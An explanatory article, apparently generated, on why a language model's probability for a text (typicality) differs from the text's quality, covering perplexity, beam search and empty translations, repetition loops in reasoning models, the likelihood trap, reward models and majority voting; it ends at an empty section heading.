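# Typicality mistaken for quality in decoding, reward modeling and evaluation

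## What separates typical text from good text?

Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Such models now write, translate and answer questions, and other systems built on them rank or grade the results. Many steps in this process require choosing the better of two texts, and the model's own probability is the most readily available score. That probability measures how predictable a text is, but engineers and researchers have repeatedly treated it as a measure of whether the text is correct, useful or well made.

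### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, give a small example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a system picks one of these, adds it to the end and runs the model again for the next position. To score a text that already exists, it picks nothing. It reads off the probability of each token that actually occurs, given everything before it, and the chain rule of probability multiplies these into a probability for the whole text:

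P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, or about 0.016. For a page of text the product would be too small for a computer to store, so software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The natural logarithms here are −0.69, −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39. They add up to −4.16, which is an average log-probability of −1.04 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per token. Dropping the minus sign and taking the exponential gives the perplexity, e^1.04 = 2.83, which is lower for more predictable text.

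Perplexity can be read as a number of choices. The four-token text is as predictable as one in which every token came from 2.83 equally likely options. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, illustrate this with a language of three colour words. If all three are equally likely, any text has a perplexity of 3. If "red" has a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89.

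Each extra token multiplies a text's total probability by a number no greater than one, so total probability favours short texts. A two-token text with probabilities 0.25 and 0.25 has a total of 1/16, four times that of the longer text above, but its perplexity is 4, which makes it less predictable per token. A system that ranks by total probability would therefore choose the two-token text, while one that ranks by the per-token average would choose the longer text.

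A text's perplexity also depends on the model that scores it, so a text is typical only relative to a particular model. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored the same test articles with each. The perplexities were 962, 170 and 109, falling as the models used more of the preceding words. Perplexities can be compared between models only if the models share a vocabulary.

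Typicality here means predictability, usually measured as average log-probability per token. It differs from the typical set in information theory, which contains the outputs whose log-probability is close to what random sampling usually gives. The single most probable output often lies outside that set.

### Quality needs a separate yardstick

Quality is how well a text serves its purpose. Judging it requires something other than the text's probability, such as an answer key, a test that runs the code, or an expert reader. Both typical and unusual text can be good or bad by that standard. The four answers below to "Why are summers warmer than winters?" are sorted by how familiar each explanation is.

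| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | The Earth's axis is tilted, so in summer the sun's rays arrive more directly. | The Earth is closer to the sun in summer. |
| Unusual | At noon in Oslo, a December sunbeam is spread over about seven times as much ground as a June one. | Bees warm the fields by beating their wings. |

A scorer that rates text by its predictability will tend to overrate familiar mistakes and underrate correct but unfamiliar answers.

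Part of the difficulty is that people don't write only to describe the world. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, separate three quantities that users often confuse: how frequent a piece of text is, how likely the event it describes is, and how good it would be as a response. In their example, language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. This may accurately reflect what people write, but it is a poor guide to the colour of bananas.

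Grammar shows the same mixture in a form that is easier to analyse. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a sentence s as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

where m is the message the writer has in mind, g records whether the writer put it into words without a grammatical error, and the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. An unlikely message can therefore drag down a faultless sentence. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", since people on Earth have little occasion to write about several moons. Noam Chomsky made the point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence that was grammatical and, at the time, wildly improbable.

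When two sentences convey nearly the same message, as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" do, the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects the error. Linguists call these sentences a minimal pair. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The account predicts that probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they don't come in matched pairs. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that log-probability did not reliably separate them, while a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, did so fairly well.

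### Improbable or impossible?

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones, even when the possible event is odd. They took sentences from earlier psychology experiments and changed one word. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…" could end with "doctor" (ordinary), "patient" or "guest" (unusual but possible), or "medication" or "stamp" (impossible, since neither can discover anything). "Medication" is related to the topic of the sentence, while "guest" and "stamp" are not. A model passed an item if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The English results below cover models from ten families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral.

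| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs passed, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 96–100% |
| doctor | medication | 86–98% |
| patient | medication | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 17–43% |

In the last row, every model did worse than chance. The models usually gave the impossible sentence the higher probability, because relatedness to the topic outweighed possibility. Accuracy on the Mandarin version was 22–50%. Larger models were no better. Michaelov and colleagues also tracked the Pythia models, a research series ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. Accuracy improved on the other comparisons, but on this one it never rose above chance, and the largest model finished at 29%.

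The test is narrow. It has 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs per comparison, and every impossible sentence gives an inanimate thing a role that only a living being could fill. Word frequency also affected the scores. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. More important here, the experiment compared sentence probabilities and did not ask the models what can happen.

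In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded models' internal activity on pairs of sentences, one describing a probable event and the other an impossible one. They subtracted the activity for one sentence from that for the other, then averaged the differences into a single direction. They did the same for other pairs of categories, such as improbable and impossible. In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentence pairs at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better.

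They then tried to predict which scenarios human participants would call possible. Of the participants, 97% said that someone could clean a road, and 5% said that someone could clean a cloud. A predictor that used the internal directions of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, gave 0.94 for the road and 0.09 for the cloud. A predictor that used sentence probability gave 0.62 and 0.57. So a model can contain the information that separates the odd from the impossible even when sentence probability doesn't show it clearly, because that probability also depends on topic, word frequency and much else. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* is therefore stronger evidence that sentence probability is a poor measure of what models know than that models lack the knowledge.

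### Four kinds of model

A base model has only been pretrained. Developers run it over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of each token that came next. They minimise the average negative log-probability of these tokens, which perplexity also expresses. This training favours true sentences over false ones only where true sentences are more common, so a base model is usually the best choice for measuring typicality.

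Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference training or reinforcement learning then shifts the model towards responses that people chose or that a scorer rated highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers these stages in detail. As Wagner and Abend point out, a model that only maximised its reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. An assistant's probabilities therefore reflect both what people commonly write and what its trainers rewarded, so a text that is typical for the assistant may be unusual for its base model.

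A reward model supplies many of those scores. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and developers train the reward model to give each answer a number, r, that accounts for such choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Only the difference counts, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The formula gives the probability that a rater picks an answer, not the probability that a language model would write it, and the Bradley–Terry model contains no term for typicality. Its weakness is the assumption that one number per answer can represent what people want. According to the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, real preferences break that assumption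 because they change over time, depend on how the question is asked, are sometimes cyclic (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one.

A model judge does similar work without special training. A developer gives a general-purpose language model a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and the model assigns a mark or picks a winner. Judges are cheap, so they are common in evaluation. But checking them for bias requires an outside standard, because a judge that marks its own answers above a rival's may have written better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) collects separate "gold" judgments as a stand-in for true quality and counts only the part of a judge's mark above them as self-preference.

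### Four errors that are easily run together

People who complain that AI systems "reward the average" may mean any of four faults. These faults arise in different places, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The most obvious way to mistake typicality for quality is to use probability directly as the objective. Greedy decoding, the simplest way of generating text, takes the most probable token at every step, and Jurafsky and Martin describe the result as generic and often quite repetitive. Choosing tokens differently fixes this fault, which involves no rater or reward model.

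Probability can also affect scores that are meant to measure something else. When a model judges which of two answers is more helpful, its verdict can depend on how predictable it finds each one. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most of the judges it tested rated answers with lower perplexity more favorably. It proposed this as an explanation of self-preference, since a model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model. That explanation is disputed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only answers that each judge found highly predictable, and self-preference persisted, clearly on programming tasks but barely on health questions.

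Human raters may themselves prefer familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which summarises 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are matched on correctness. Better statistics will not remove this typicality bias, because a reward model that reproduced the raters' choices perfectly would reproduce the bias too.

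Finally, a scorer may reward a surface feature that correlated with approval in its training data. The standard example is length. If raters often chose the longer answer because it was more complete, a reward model can learn to reward length itself. This fault need not come from a preference for high-probability text, because a long answer gets the extra points whether it is full of clichés or full of rare words and strange claims.

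Controlled comparisons are needed to tell the four apart. If two answers match in quality and length but differ in perplexity, a scorer that consistently picks the more predictable one has either a leak or an inherited preference, and the raters' own choices on the same pairs help show which. If the answers match in quality and perplexity but differ in length, a consistent preference for the longer one points to the surface feature.

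## Why does the most probable text turn out badly?

A language model supplies probabilities, and a decoding procedure uses them to produce a text. When researchers got closer to the mode, the single most probable output, the text often got worse. Some outputs repeated themselves, and some were empty. Finding the mode would be ideal if better texts always had higher probabilities, but these results show that they don't.

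### Greedy decoding and beam search

No computer can check every possible text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more 20-token texts than atoms in the observable universe, so decoders examine only a small fraction of the possible texts.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step until it picks the end-of-text token. It never reconsiders a choice, so it can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.5 or "A" with probability 0.4. The most probable token after "The" has probability 0.4, so the pair has probability 0.20. The most probable token after "A" has probability 0.9, so that pair has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding picks "The" and ends up with the less probable pair.

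Beam search lowers this risk by keeping several partial texts at once. The number it keeps, n, is the beam width.

1. Start with an empty text.
2. Extend every unfinished text on the list with every token in the vocabulary, including the end marker.
3. Keep the n texts with the highest total probability. Finished texts stay on the list and compete with the rest.
4. Stop if the best text on the list has ended. Otherwise return to step 2.

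With a beam width of 2, the search keeps both "The" and "A" after the first round and finds the text with probability 0.36. A width of 1 gives greedy decoding. Wider beams usually get closer to the mode but may still miss it, because the search can discard the opening of the most probable text early.

### The most probable translation is often empty

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable text. Adding tokens only lowers a text's total probability, so the search can stop extending a partial text once it is less probable than the best finished text found so far. The method was too slow for everyday use, but it let them check what beam search had missed. They translated 2,169 English news sentences into German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale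 from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Sentences where search missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For over half the sentences, the model's most probable translation was the end marker alone. Beam search had produced usable translations only because it failed to find this empty output. Even with a beam width of 100, it failed to find the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences, but BLEU had already begun to fall because the translations were getting too short. On a subset with about half the sentences, BLEU was 37.0 at a width of 10, 36.7 at 30 and 27.2 with exact search.

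In three other models, including a stronger competition system, the most probable translation was also empty for 26–48% of sentences. Long sentences were affected most, including almost all of those above 40 tokens. Banning very short translations didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source sentence's length, many were still only 30–50% of it. Ranking by the per-token average corrected the lengths, but exact search then scored 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

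### Stories that repeat themselves

Someone continuing a story has far more choice about content than a translator does. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.7% of passages were repetitive, compared with 28.9% for beam search with a beam width of 16 and 0.3% for human text.

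Given an opening about unicorns in the Andes, a model using a beam of 32 wrote a sentence about researchers at a Mexican university and then repeated the university's name over and over. With a beam of 64 or more, it stopped immediately after the opening. Wider beams reduced repetition overall, but largely because they produced less text.

GPT-2 gave the loops it produced with greedy and beam search a far higher probability per token than it gave human writing. Their perplexity under the model was about 1.5, compared with 12.4 for human text. It is therefore unlikely that the output was bad because the search missed better texts with even higher probabilities. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities went too far the other way, producing often incoherent text with a perplexity of 22.7. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from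 the most likely tokens.

### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces (a 30-gram) appeared in it at least 20 times. A looser test, which required only ten appearances of a 10-gram, flagged 49% of the responses from QwQ-32B, but nearly all the extra responses it flagged across the models were harmless, such as working that kept reusing one formula.

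| Model | Looping responses under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B / 7B / 32B | 76% / 49% / 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning / reasoning-plus | 43% / 45% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B / 7B | 30% / 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models are students trained on reasoning written by QwQ-32B (B stands for billions of parameters). One student looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher in only 4%, which would not happen if the student had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly. The smaller student also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of attempts at the 20 hardest and 13% at the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often got stuck repeating that they were about to present the answer after solving a problem, and they solved more of the easy ones.

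Raising the temperature removed most of the looping. Temperature, T, controls how strongly decoding favours the most likely tokens. Each token's probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 0.1. Greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches zero.

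Higher temperatures can break loops, but they didn't make the students reason like their teacher, and the students' responses remained much longer. Pipis and colleagues also cut off one of the smaller student's responses just before its final loop and had both models continue from there. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They then drew 50 continuations from each model at T = 0.7 and had GPT-5 check whether each contained any of the key steps towards a solution. Only one of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At T = 1 the counts were 8 and 32, so even with more randomness the student was much less likely to find a key step.

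### Newer models still loop

According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), model providers usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1, partly to avoid loops. Sampling at these temperatures appears to reduce loops but not eliminate them. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), Qwen3-8B reviewed 200 stories, and its loop rate fell from 14.5% under greedy decoding to 4.5% at T = 1.

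Strong commercial models loop much less than small open ones. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems meant to provoke loops, such as long divisions and the Tower of Hanoi. The 7B distilled Qwen model looped on 62% of them. With thinking switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped on about 5%, almost always by repeating digits rather than sentences. Neither looped on any AIME 2025 problem.

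Researchers disagree about whether larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues found no significant link with size, although the loop rate of their distilled Qwen models fell from 62% at 7B to 50% at 32B, while that of Qwen3 models stayed near 30% at every size. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, shows a clear decline with size. After supervised fine-tuning, the loop rate was 31.1% for the 0.9B model and 5.4% for the 375B model. The developers counted a loop when any unit of text was repeated four times in a row and the repetition covered at least 60 characters, so their rates can't be compared with those for AIME. The models again looped most at low temperatures. The 7B model looped in 18.8% of responses at T = 0.1 and 7.7% at T = 0.6. Further training against the tokens that opened loops cut the average loop rate across six models from 13.8% to 1.2%.

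Some tasks cause loops even at ordinary temperatures. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists at T = 0.7. The smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one list, entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans". The prompts were chosen to trigger loops, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Loops can also repeat a line of reasoning without repeating exact words. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that, in failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems, models kept returning to approaches they had already rejected as wrong, under both greedy decoding and random sampling.

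### The mode is not a representative text

Part of the explanation applies even if the model has no faults. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result of every flip. That sequence is 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million, times as probable as any one sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But its probability is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so nobody should expect to see it. Sequences with exactly 60 heads make up about 8% of runs because there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ of them.

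The typical set is defined by average log-probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is flipped 100 times. A run of 100 heads averages −0.51 nats per flip, and a run with 60 heads averages −0.67. About 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads, which gives averages between −0.71 and −0.63. If we take that range as the tolerance, these runs form the typical set, and the mode, which is the all-heads run, lies well outside it.

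Similarly, writers often choose a predictable word, but not every time, and the less predictable words carry much of the information. A text that takes the most likely word at every position is like the run of 100 heads. Holtzman and colleagues suggest a reason specific to language, which is that people avoid stating the obvious. If so, training a larger model on the same objective would not make its most probable text more like human writing.

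This explanation accounts well for bland prose, and it would apply even to a perfect model. It explains loops in a mathematical argument less well, because a careful writer would want the most likely step each time. The coin example also depends on the text being long and varied. When a question has one short correct answer, the most probable answer can be exactly what the reader wants.

### Specific options split the probability

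A generic option can be the most probable one simply because the remaining probability is divided among many alternatives. Pipis and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that can't tell certain situations apart. Suppose there are n equally common situations, each with a different useful step. In the training data, the writer takes the useful step with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a generic step, such as restating the problem, which is the same in every situation.

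A model that can't distinguish the situations has to use one set of probabilities for all of them. Let q₀ be its probability for the generic step and qᵢ its probability for useful step i. Training maximises the average log-probability of the steps in the data:

p log q₀ + ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

The best solution matches the overall frequencies, so q₀ = p and each qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each useful step gets 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the generic step gets 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore picks the generic step, although the writers in the training data took a useful step 70% of the time. With two situations, each useful step would get 0.35, and greedy decoding would pick one of them.

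If the generic step leads back to the same point, greedy decoding repeats it forever. Random sampling gets out of this loop, but it picks the right step only 14% of the time and a step meant for another situation 56% of the time. If the other five steps were all good in the same situation, as five openings for a story might be, the generic step would still be the most probable, but random sampling would pick a good step 70% of the time.

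Pipis and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. A small model had to walk from a start to a junction and then take one of five paths, only one of which led to the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Returning was easier to learn than choosing the right path. Under greedy decoding, the model went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, less than the 20% expected from guessing.

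They then added some exploration of wrong paths to the training walks. At T = 1, the model reached the goal 72% of the time, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Shortening the paths made the right choice easier to learn, and looping almost disappeared. This matches the difference between hard and easy AIME problems, although the steps in real reasoning are much harder to define and count.

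### The model has learned the wrong probabilities

The proposition involves one learning error, a failure to tell situations apart, but other learning errors favour short or repetitive text more directly. Label smoothing, a common training method in translation, moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others, including the end marker. If training spreads a tenth of the probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, a model that matches those targets will give the end marker a probability of about 3 in a million, even at the first position. A 20-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 1 in a million, so the empty translation is more probable.

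Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, measured how much such choices matter. For 64.7% of sentences, their standard English–German model's most probable translation was empty. Without label smoothing, the figure was 34.9%. Adding a model's own translations of the training sentences to the data reduced it to 0.9%. The three models' BLEU scores were between 26.8 and 28.1, so ordinary testing would barely have revealed the difference. Predicting one token at a time therefore doesn't inevitably make an empty translation the most probable. The 0.9% result also fits the argument about splitting, though, because machine translations probably vary less than human ones, which leaves more probability for each.

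Learning errors are hard to measure in real language because nobody knows its true probabilities. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) avoided this problem by using one GPT-2 model to define an artificial language and training other models on a million sentences from it. The new models gave too little probability to genuine sentences, especially rare ones, and too much to ill-formed sentences, but they didn't overestimate the language's most probable sentences. This supports the claim that models distort probabilities, but not the narrower claim that they exaggerate whatever is already most probable.

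Holtzman and colleagues found that in GPT-2, each repeat of a phrase raised the probability of another, even for most phrases they had picked at random. A model may learn this from very little training data. When Pipis and colleagues made one training walk in a thousand an endless loop, their model's probability of returning to the start climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant. This rising probability helps explain why a higher temperature can prevent a loop more easily than it can end one. If each token in a 20-token loop has reached a probability of 0.9999, sampling at T = 1 will leave the loop only about once in 500 repeats.

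Even tiny errors can cause loops if they persist. In another version of the path task, the training walks chose each of the five paths equally often. The trained model gave the paths nearly equal probabilities, but the most probable path was usually the same from one visit to the next. Greedy decoding kept choosing that path and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At every higher temperature tested, the model succeeded in about 99% of cases, and at T = 1 its walks were as short as the training walks. Raising the temperature can thus offset small errors almost completely, but in the harder task, where the errors were larger, the walks were still nearly three times too long.

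### Is the mode bad, or only hidden?

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a small number of degenerate outputs cause the problem, and that good texts rank just below them in probability. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is another name for seeking the mode, the most probable text.) Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, but a fraction ε of the training examples contains one of ten stock errors instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, and each error has a probability of ε/10, so an error becomes the mode once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If there were only 20 good outputs, as there might be for a short translation, errors would have to make up more than a third of the data.

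Probability is split among whole texts in the same way. Even a perfect model's most probable text would be bad, though texts drawn from the model at random would almost never contain an error. If this explanation is right, open-ended requests should be affected most, and Yoshida and colleagues found that they were. For LLaMA-7B, a base model, the most probable text was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. For two versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%.

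They then searched for the most probable output of a given length. These are some results for a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand:

| Required length | Log-probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.91 | (empty) |
| 4 tokens | −9.22 | Four people died |
| 8 tokens | −10.37 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 12 tokens | −9.60 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

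The empty output is only about five times as probable as the good translation in the last row. Nearly all the translations and stories found this way were fluent when the required length left room for a full sentence. In a similar earlier experiment, Stahlberg and Byrne fixed each translation at the length of the human one, and exact search scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search.

These results show that highly probable text can be good even when the mode is empty, but not that the mode is a good target for an essay. The exact search covered only outputs of up to 12 tokens, and the coin argument applies only weakly at that length, because 12 heads in a row turn up about once in 460 runs, while 100 in a row essentially never do. Someone also has to supply the right length, and length is not the only problem, since some of LLaMA-7B's modes merely repeated the prompt.

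Yoshida and colleagues tried to avoid several faults at once by guiding a beam search with a classifier trained on a reward model's scores. Human raters preferred the guided answers 55% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5%, with the rest tied. But the reward model adds a separate judgment of quality, so this result is weaker evidence about what decoding can achieve with the language model's own probabilities.

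Looping offers a more direct test, since loops can be removed without teaching a model anything new about mathematics or code. Liquid AI, a developer of small models, reported in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) that training against loop-opening tokens cut Qwen3.5-4B's loop rate under greedy decoding from 22.9% to 1%. The model's test scores rose most at low temperatures. After this training, both Qwen3.5-4B and one of Liquid AI's own models scored best when decoding was close to greedy, and worse near T = 1.

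## When is high probability a sign of quality?

Liquid AI's results suggest that on some tasks, the more probable output is usually better. Human ratings of ordinary prose follow a similar pattern, up to a point.

### Ratings rise, then fall

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, had GPT-2 continue the openings of real texts. They picked 100 continuations with widely different probabilities and asked 146 crowdworkers to rate them on a five-point scale. Average ratings rose with log-probability until about −58 and then fell. They called this the likelihood trap. Three continuations of a complaint about a company's phone menu show the range:

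| Log-probability | Continuation |
|---|---|
| −229 | A string of names and broken words |
| −86 | A coherent grumble about the company's excuses |
| −23 | The complaint's own opening, repeated almost word for word |

The main part of the study used continuations of exactly 30 tokens, so the turning point of −58 is −1.9 nats per token, a perplexity of about 7. This is between the perplexities of the greedy loops and the human text in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment.

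Fewer than 0.5% of the texts that the model produced by random sampling were more probable than the turning point. So among nearly all the texts such a model ordinarily writes, the more probable ones tend to be better. The decline in quality past that point matters when a search or a training reward pushes outputs into the most probable 0.5%. The curve is coarse because each point averages five texts, and it comes from one 2019 model, so the turning point may differ for other models.

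### The right amount of information

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offered an explanation for the curve. Information theory defines the information in a text as its negative log-probability, so a predictable text carries little information and a surprising one carries a lot. The average over all texts, weighted by their probabilities, is the entropy, H. According to their expected-information hypothesis, a text y seems human when its information is close to the entropy of human language:

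H − ε ≤ −log p(y) ≤ H + ε

where ε is some small margin. Text with much less information bores the reader, and text with much more is hard to follow. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the equivalent would be to prefer runs with about 60 heads to the run of 100.

Nobody knows the entropy of human language, so Meister and colleagues used the entropy of language models instead. One model generated stories from prompts and another summarised news articles. For each input, the researchers estimated the model's entropy from 100 random samples. They then generated texts with a range of decoding methods, including greedy search, beam search and nucleus sampling, and had five people rate each of more than 3,000 texts.

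In the story task, the human stories and the best-rated machine stories had information content close to the model's entropy, while the worst-rated ones had much less. Stories within one standard deviation of the entropy received higher ratings on average (p < 0.001). Meister and colleagues also found that the human story and the three best-rated texts for each prompt fell within this range more often than random samples from the model did, a difference significant at the 1% level.

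They called this evidence preliminary, and the study's design limits it. Human stories should have about average surprisal under a model trained to predict human writing, whether or not readers care about surprisal, so including those stories makes the second test easier to pass. Most of the worst texts were also on the low-information side, so the study is better evidence about dull text than about confusing text. Even a text with the right amount of information can be false. For example, an explanation that attributes summer to the Earth's distance from the sun may carry about as much information as one that attributes it to the tilt of the Earth's axis.

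### A trade-off in aligned models

Both studies used models trained only to predict or summarise text. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied models that had also undergone preference training. They compared each text's reward with its probability under the model before preference training.

Let p be the earlier model and r(y) the reward model's score for text y. With the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model, of strength β, the ideal result of preference training is

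p₊(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log p(y) + r(y)/β = log p₊(y) + log Z

If we average both sides over a large corpus of texts drawn from p₊, log Z stays constant and the average of log p₊ settles near the negative of p₊'s entropy. The two averages on the left must therefore add up to nearly the same number for every such corpus. With β = 1, if one corpus has an average log-probability of −100 and an average reward of 2, another with an average log-probability of −103 should have an average reward of about 5.

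In a very large corpus, log-probability and reward each settle near their own averages too, so corpora drawn in the same way barely differ in either. To get more varied corpora, Tan and colleagues sampled from a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, using 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Changing the temperature also changes the average of log p₊, so the algebra alone doesn't guarantee a trade-off across these settings. Tan and colleagues still found one, with a correlation of −0.93 between average log-probability and average reward across corpora. Higher temperatures gave less probable text with higher rewards.

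Among individual texts, the relation ran the other way, with a rank correlation of +0.38. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It can arise when texts differ much more from one another than the corpora do, as in this invented example:

| Sampling | Likelier text | Less likely text | Corpus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | −50, reward 3.0 | −150, reward 0.0 | −100, reward 1.5 |
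| High temperature | −60, reward 3.5 | −160, reward 0.5 | −110, reward 2.0 |

Within each row, the more likely text has the higher reward, but the row with the higher average probability has the lower average reward. So a developer choosing between two finished answers could treat a higher probability under the earlier model as weak evidence that an answer is better. But lowering the temperature to get more likely answers overall could still reduce the average reward.

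In this experiment, "quality" means a reward model's score, which no human rater checked. The probabilities are totals for whole texts, so differences in length may explain part of both correlations.

### Voting on the answer

Probability is spread across the many good solutions to a mathematics problem, as it is across good stories, but the good solutions all end in the same answer. Majority voting uses this by sampling many solutions and returning the most common final answer. Solutions that reach the same answer are counted together, so an answer can be the most common even if each solution leading to it is improbable.

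Despite the name, an answer needs only more votes than any other, not more than half. Consider two questions on which a model is right 40% of the time:

| | Right answer | Wrong answers | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 40% | Six answers at 10% each | Right answer |
| Shared misconception | 40% | One answer at 50%, the rest 10% in total | Misconception |

With 100 samples, the right answer to the first question gets about 40 votes and each rival about 10, so it almost always wins. The right answer to the second question wins only about one time in seven, which is less often than a single sample would be right. Adding samples lowers its chance of winning further, to less than one in a thousand with 1,000 samples.

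*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model's most common answer is not always right, especially on complex problems, where most of its answers may share a systematic error.

### Sharpening whole texts

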